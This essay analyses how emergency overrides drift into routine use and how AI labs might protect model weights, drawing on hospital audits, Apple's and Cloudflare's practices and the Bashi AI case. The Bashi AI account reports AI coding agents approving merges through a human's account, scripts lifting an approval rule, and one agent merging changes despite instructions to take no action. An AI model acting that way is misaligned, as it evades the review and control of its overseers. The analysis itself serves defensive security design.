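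*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes an emergency exception that spread at Bashi AI, a London start-up with three engineers that builds software for credit funds. Manji, the technical lead, directed many AI coding agents at once. The company required a second person's approval and a passing test before anyone merged a change into the main copy of the code. On 29 September 2026, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. From 30 September, the team worked on a security problem under a recorded emergency exception. First a separate script and then the team's ordinary merge script lifted the rule before each merge and restored it afterwards.

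Within days, the emergency exception had become a built-in step of the everyday tool. Seventeen merges broke the rule in this period. Thirteen were approved afterwards and four never were. Some may have been urgent, given the security problem. The team ended the exception, and from 3 October to mid-October all 263 merges into the main copy had an approval and a passing test. The evidence covers one small company over a few weeks, but Manji checked every merge against the records and had little to gain from publishing the result.

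Programming tools make such exceptions easy. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) covers 15 mechanisms that require a step in work with coding agents. It finds that vendors describe 13 of them as ones users can turn on, turn off or get permission to bypass. On GitHub, which Bashi AI uses for its code, the restrictions that protect the main copy of a project's code don't apply to administrators by default.

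Individual programmers also switch off controls that interrupt them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users for permission before it ran commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips these prompts or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. A programmer working on a web page risks much less than an engineer with access to model weights, so labs shouldn't expect the same rates. None of these cases shows whether ease or the lack of review matters more, because in every case people could lift the controls easily and without first justifying it to a reviewer.

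### Is the pressure at a lab similar?

Far fewer people have access to a lab's model weights than to a hospital's patient records, although the number may not be small. Building a large model takes many teams, which results in "many people with access to the model weights", according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). It recommends giving access only to people who need it, for only as long as they need it, and having a dedicated team monitor how they use it. This is easier with a small group, because a supervisor can know what each of 30 engineers is working on, which nobody could do for Sørlandet's 588 secretaries. But a small group can still have problems, as Bashi AI's three engineers found, and it has fewer people available at night to approve a request.

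The biggest difference seems to be that no one's life depends on how quickly a lab engineer gets approval. This might reassure labs if medical urgency explained the heavy use of overrides in hospitals, but only one override in 187 at Sørlandet was for an emergency, and secretaries and administrative officers made about half of all overrides. Most of the pressure came from letters, phone calls and quality checks, and a lab has its own versions of these. A training run might keep crashing, a researcher might need an unusual measurement of a model's internals, or a team might want a copy of a checkpoint on another computing cluster. These examples are guesses, since no lab has published a list of these pressures.

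The Sørlandet figures support this reply less than they seem to. Self-authorised access is meant for ordinary work, so its 33,000 uses don't show that an emergency route became routine. Only the evidence from the unnamed trust shows that, and it consists of interviews and a printout, with no published count.

Urgency may also have had an indirect effect. Hospitals let staff open records on their own authority partly because a delay could kill someone, and that leniency extends to secretaries as well as surgeons. A lab has less reason to make its override so easy. Fewer of its staff also need access, because hardly any job at a lab requires a person to read the weights, whereas a hospital secretary has to read a record to write a letter about it.

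Labs also face different intruders from hospitals, where most snooping is by colleagues curious about someone they know. A lab has to consider foreign intelligence services. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces a list of attack routes from the 2024 report on securing weights by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, and the routes that go through staff include bribes, extortion and planting a job candidate. The threat from such groups probably makes engineers more careful than nurses, because they know someone may want what they are guarding. It also makes routine use of an override more dangerous, since a bribed engineer would be much harder to notice if her colleagues used the override every day.

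Nobody knows how often such attempts happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is somewhat reassuring, but a state that stole a model would try to keep the theft secret, and the company might not notice or disclose it.

Finally, a lab has the advantage of protecting only a few very valuable sets of files, while a hospital is protecting hundreds of thousands of records that staff need on every ward. Model weights can stay on secured servers in one place, unlike a lab's research insights, which are spread through code, documents and conversations, as a July 2026 RAND report points out.

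The pressure to work around access controls is probably real at an AI lab but weaker than in a hospital. It comes from convenience and outages, and a lab can remove much of it by building tools that do the work without exposing the weights to anyone. The hospital evidence is a good reason to expect drift at a lab that hasn't built such tools, but it applies much less to a lab that has.

### What would one misuse cost?

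The harm from routine use of the override depends on how often people misuse it and what each misuse exposes. Suppose, for illustration, that one use in 10,000 is misuse at both a hospital and an AI lab.

If 1 in 10,000 overrides were a misuse, a hospital trust with 16,000 overrides a month would have about 1.6 misuses a month, or 19 a year, each exposing one patient's record. If a lab's staff used an emergency route to the weights 50 times a year, the chance of at least one misuse at the same rate would be 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50, or about 0.5%, but that one misuse could expose the whole model.

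A crude estimate in dollars gives a sense of scale. Leading closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If losing control of one does only 100 million dollars of harm, a 0.5% chance of that each year costs 500,000 dollars a year on average. The hospital's 19 misuses would be worse only if they averaged more than about 26,000 dollars of harm each. The estimate leaves out whatever a thief might do with the model, which could matter far more than its development cost.

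The lab's risk grows quickly if use becomes routine.

| Uses of the lab's override | Uses a year | Chance of at least one misuse in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 a year | 50 | 0.5% |
| 50 a month | 600 | 5.8% |
| 50 a week | 2,600 | 23% |
| 50 a day | 18,250 | 84% |

The table overstates the effect of drift because it applies the same misuse rate to routine debugging sessions as to rare emergencies, even though more frequent logins by honest engineers don't make a dishonest colleague more likely to steal.

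A more realistic model may tie the risk to the number of people who can use the override. If ten engineers have it and each has a one in 2,000 chance of misusing it in a given year, the yearly risk is again 0.5%. If the lab gives it to 200 people after a bad outage, the risk rises to about 9.5%, however often they use it. On this view, routine use is harmful because it gives the lab a reason to extend access to more people and fills the log with harmless entries that make a theft hard to spot.

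Low volume also makes it practical to review every use. At three minutes each, reading a month of the hospital's overrides would take 800 hours. A lab with 50 uses a year could spend a full working day reviewing each one, which would take less than a quarter of one employee's year. But a review the next morning can't recover stolen weights. It would be better to have someone watch each session live, able to cut it off, which is also feasible at about one session a week.

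All of this assumes that the override lets someone copy the weights. If it only lets the engineer restart a service or roll it back, misuse could cause an outage but couldn't give anyone the model. Routine use would then probably do less harm than in a hospital, where a nurse who opens a record without good reason has already read it. The fourth premise therefore holds for only some weight overrides, and the lab decides which kind it builds.

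### The case for no override

Some engineers would go further and leave out the override. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that process AI requests from the company's devices and must give staff no privileged access, even to resolve an outage. Apple argues that even when break-glass controls are well designed, it can be "exceptionally difficult to place enforceable limits on them" while someone is using them. An administrator backing up a failing server may accidentally copy users' data, and criminals seek administrators' credentials for the access they give.

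Apple removed the tools that such access depends on. The servers have no remote shell, the usual way to run commands on a distant machine, and no general-purpose logging. Only measurements that Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave them, and nobody can load extra software to gain more privileges while a server is running. Because the system has no override, staff can't come to overuse it, and nobody needs to log or review its use. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* applies the same requirement to servers in Google's data centres that use NVIDIA chips, although the full set of protections was to arrive gradually during a preview in summer 2026.

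Apple designed these rules to protect users' data, not its models, and they suit its servers unusually well. A server deletes a user's data once it has answered, so Apple can restart a faulty one without losing anything important. A lab's servers that answer customers' requests do a similar job, and a lab could plausibly run them without human access. Doing the same for training is harder because a run may last for weeks, its state is valuable, and engineers have to deal with faults that nobody foresaw.

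Apple can still change what its servers do, but only by releasing new software for them. It controls that software completely, but publishes every version so that outside researchers can inspect it. In effect, this makes an override slow and public instead of fast and private. A lab could copy part of this by requiring several people to approve any new program that handles weights, and by keeping a permanent record of each version that employees outside the team can check.

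The main danger of having no override is that staff will make their own. An engineer who is locked out might keep a spare copy of a checkpoint on a less protected cluster for next time, and it wouldn't appear in any override log. Such workarounds are common in hospitals. Cloudflare's engineers didn't report any, so workarounds aren't inevitable, but a lab should make sure it can handle foreseeable emergencies without an override before removing it. Someone also has to be able to repair the approval system itself, which may be the one override a lab can't avoid.

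### Should the system refuse when in doubt?

Hospital systems tend to allow access when in doubt, because a refusal can kill a patient. For reading or copying an AI model's weights, wrongly granting access is worse than wrongly refusing it, because a refusal prolongs an outage or delays a training run, while a grant may put the model permanently in someone else's hands.

Some outages are serious, since hospitals and others may rely on a lab's models. But a lab can nearly always end an outage without letting anyone read the weights. Even if every working copy of a model were about to be destroyed, refusing access would cost the lab a great deal of money but wouldn't give the model to a thief. Refusal therefore looks like the right default for any request that would show weights to a person or move them to a place the lab hasn't approved.

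Stopping a model is different because a mistaken shutdown is easy to reverse, so the system should let the engineer on call do it when in doubt.

Cloudflare now makes this choice separately for each service. Its systems first fall back on the last configuration that worked. If there isn't one, each service either keeps passing traffic with reduced functions or stops, depending on which would do less harm. A lab could make the same choice for each of its emergency commands. Hospitals have less room to do so because reading the record is usually both the urgent act and the risky one.

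This argument rests on how much harm each mistake would do, and the hospital evidence supports it only indirectly. The evidence does show that if a system refuses often and staff have no quick way to get a legitimate request approved, they will borrow an account that works or press for wider access. For refusal by default to last, a lab needs an approver who answers within minutes.

### Designing against drift

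**Personal credentials** should come before anything that depends on the log. The hospital evidence for this is strong: staff in several countries lent each other logins, so the log showed the wrong person. Bashi AI had the same problem with software agents. Of its 263 merges under the enforced rule, 71 (27%) had only an approval that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. GitHub recorded each as an ordinary approval by Manji. He had made some of these decisions himself and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which were which. Manji recommends giving agents their own identities and allowing only people to approve. For weights, the lab should also keep approval credentials where agents can't use them, since Manji's agents had enough access to switch off the rule they were working under.

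The evidence for handling routine exceptions and emergencies through separate routes is only moderately strong, because it comes from comparing different Norwegian hospitals, where staff often didn't know which override to use. A lab could give its engineers a quick, ordinary way to request help with a crashed training run and keep the emergency route for cases such as a failed approval system.

The most valuable measure is probably an emergency route that restores service without exporting weights, because it makes drift much less dangerous even if the lab fails to prevent it. The hospital studies can't test this measure, since a hospital override is useless unless it shows someone the record, so the support comes from engineering practice at Google and Apple. Specialists also seem to want better hardware for this. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked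 more than 20 leaders and experts to rank areas of AI security by importance. Hardware that protects weights and other components while a program is using them came fourth, and a tamper-resistant module for storing weights came eighth.

Such limits have to be part of the software. A Bashi AI agent with written instructions to report and take no action merged two changes anyway. Manji later counted 45 standing corrections the team had written for its agents and found a technical mechanism fully enforced only three.

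Large computing firms routinely have a second person who can be reached quickly to approve requests, but evidence suggests that people often approve requests without enough care. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated check to replace the prompts. An approver who gets one request a week should be more alert than someone on a fiftieth prompt, but even early in a session the testers missed about five in six of the dangerous commands.

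Approvers may judge requests better when they can see what a request is for. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to run a single command, although plans may also give people more to disagree with. A request to use a weight override should therefore state the fault, the exact command and what will happen to the files. Approvers also need a way to withhold approval until a problem is fixed. An engineer at Bashi AI approved two changes on condition that someone fixed a problem first, but the changes were merged without the fix because GitHub counts a conditional approval as an approval.

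Counting uses of break-the-glass access takes little effort, and the log analysis by Røstad and Edsberg is fairly good evidence that the log entries can help improve access rules. A lab could decide in advance that after a third use for the same reason within three months, a team must build a proper tool. The threshold is arbitrary, but setting it beforehand means nobody has to argue during an outage about whether three uses is a lot.

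A count of overrides can mislead if it leaves out normal access. Riksrevisjonen found that psychiatric and addiction departments at two trusts put no time limit on staff's normal access after a patient's discharge. Staff could keep opening those records without a prompt or a reason, and none of these openings counted as overrides. A lab that gave many people and programs standing access to model weights would also report few overrides, so it should publish, at least internally, how many have that access. It should also check the count against an independent source. Manji used about 1,000 automated queries of GitHub's records to check whether each merge had a valid approval and a passing test, and found the merges made while the rule was off. A lab could compare the storage system's record of every read of a weight file with its list of approved requests.

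Rehearsals have the least evidence behind them, although they take few resources and most engineers would call them common sense. After its outages, Cloudflare held exercises in small teams and then, on 7 April 2026, a drill with more than 200 staff, so that people would know the emergency access routes. It hasn't reported whether its staff now fix faults faster, and the hospital studies didn't examine drills. A drill would at least show whether the second approver answers the phone at night. For model weights, the lab should run the drill on a dummy model, log it separately so that it doesn't inflate the count of emergency access, and revoke any access it granted for the exercise.
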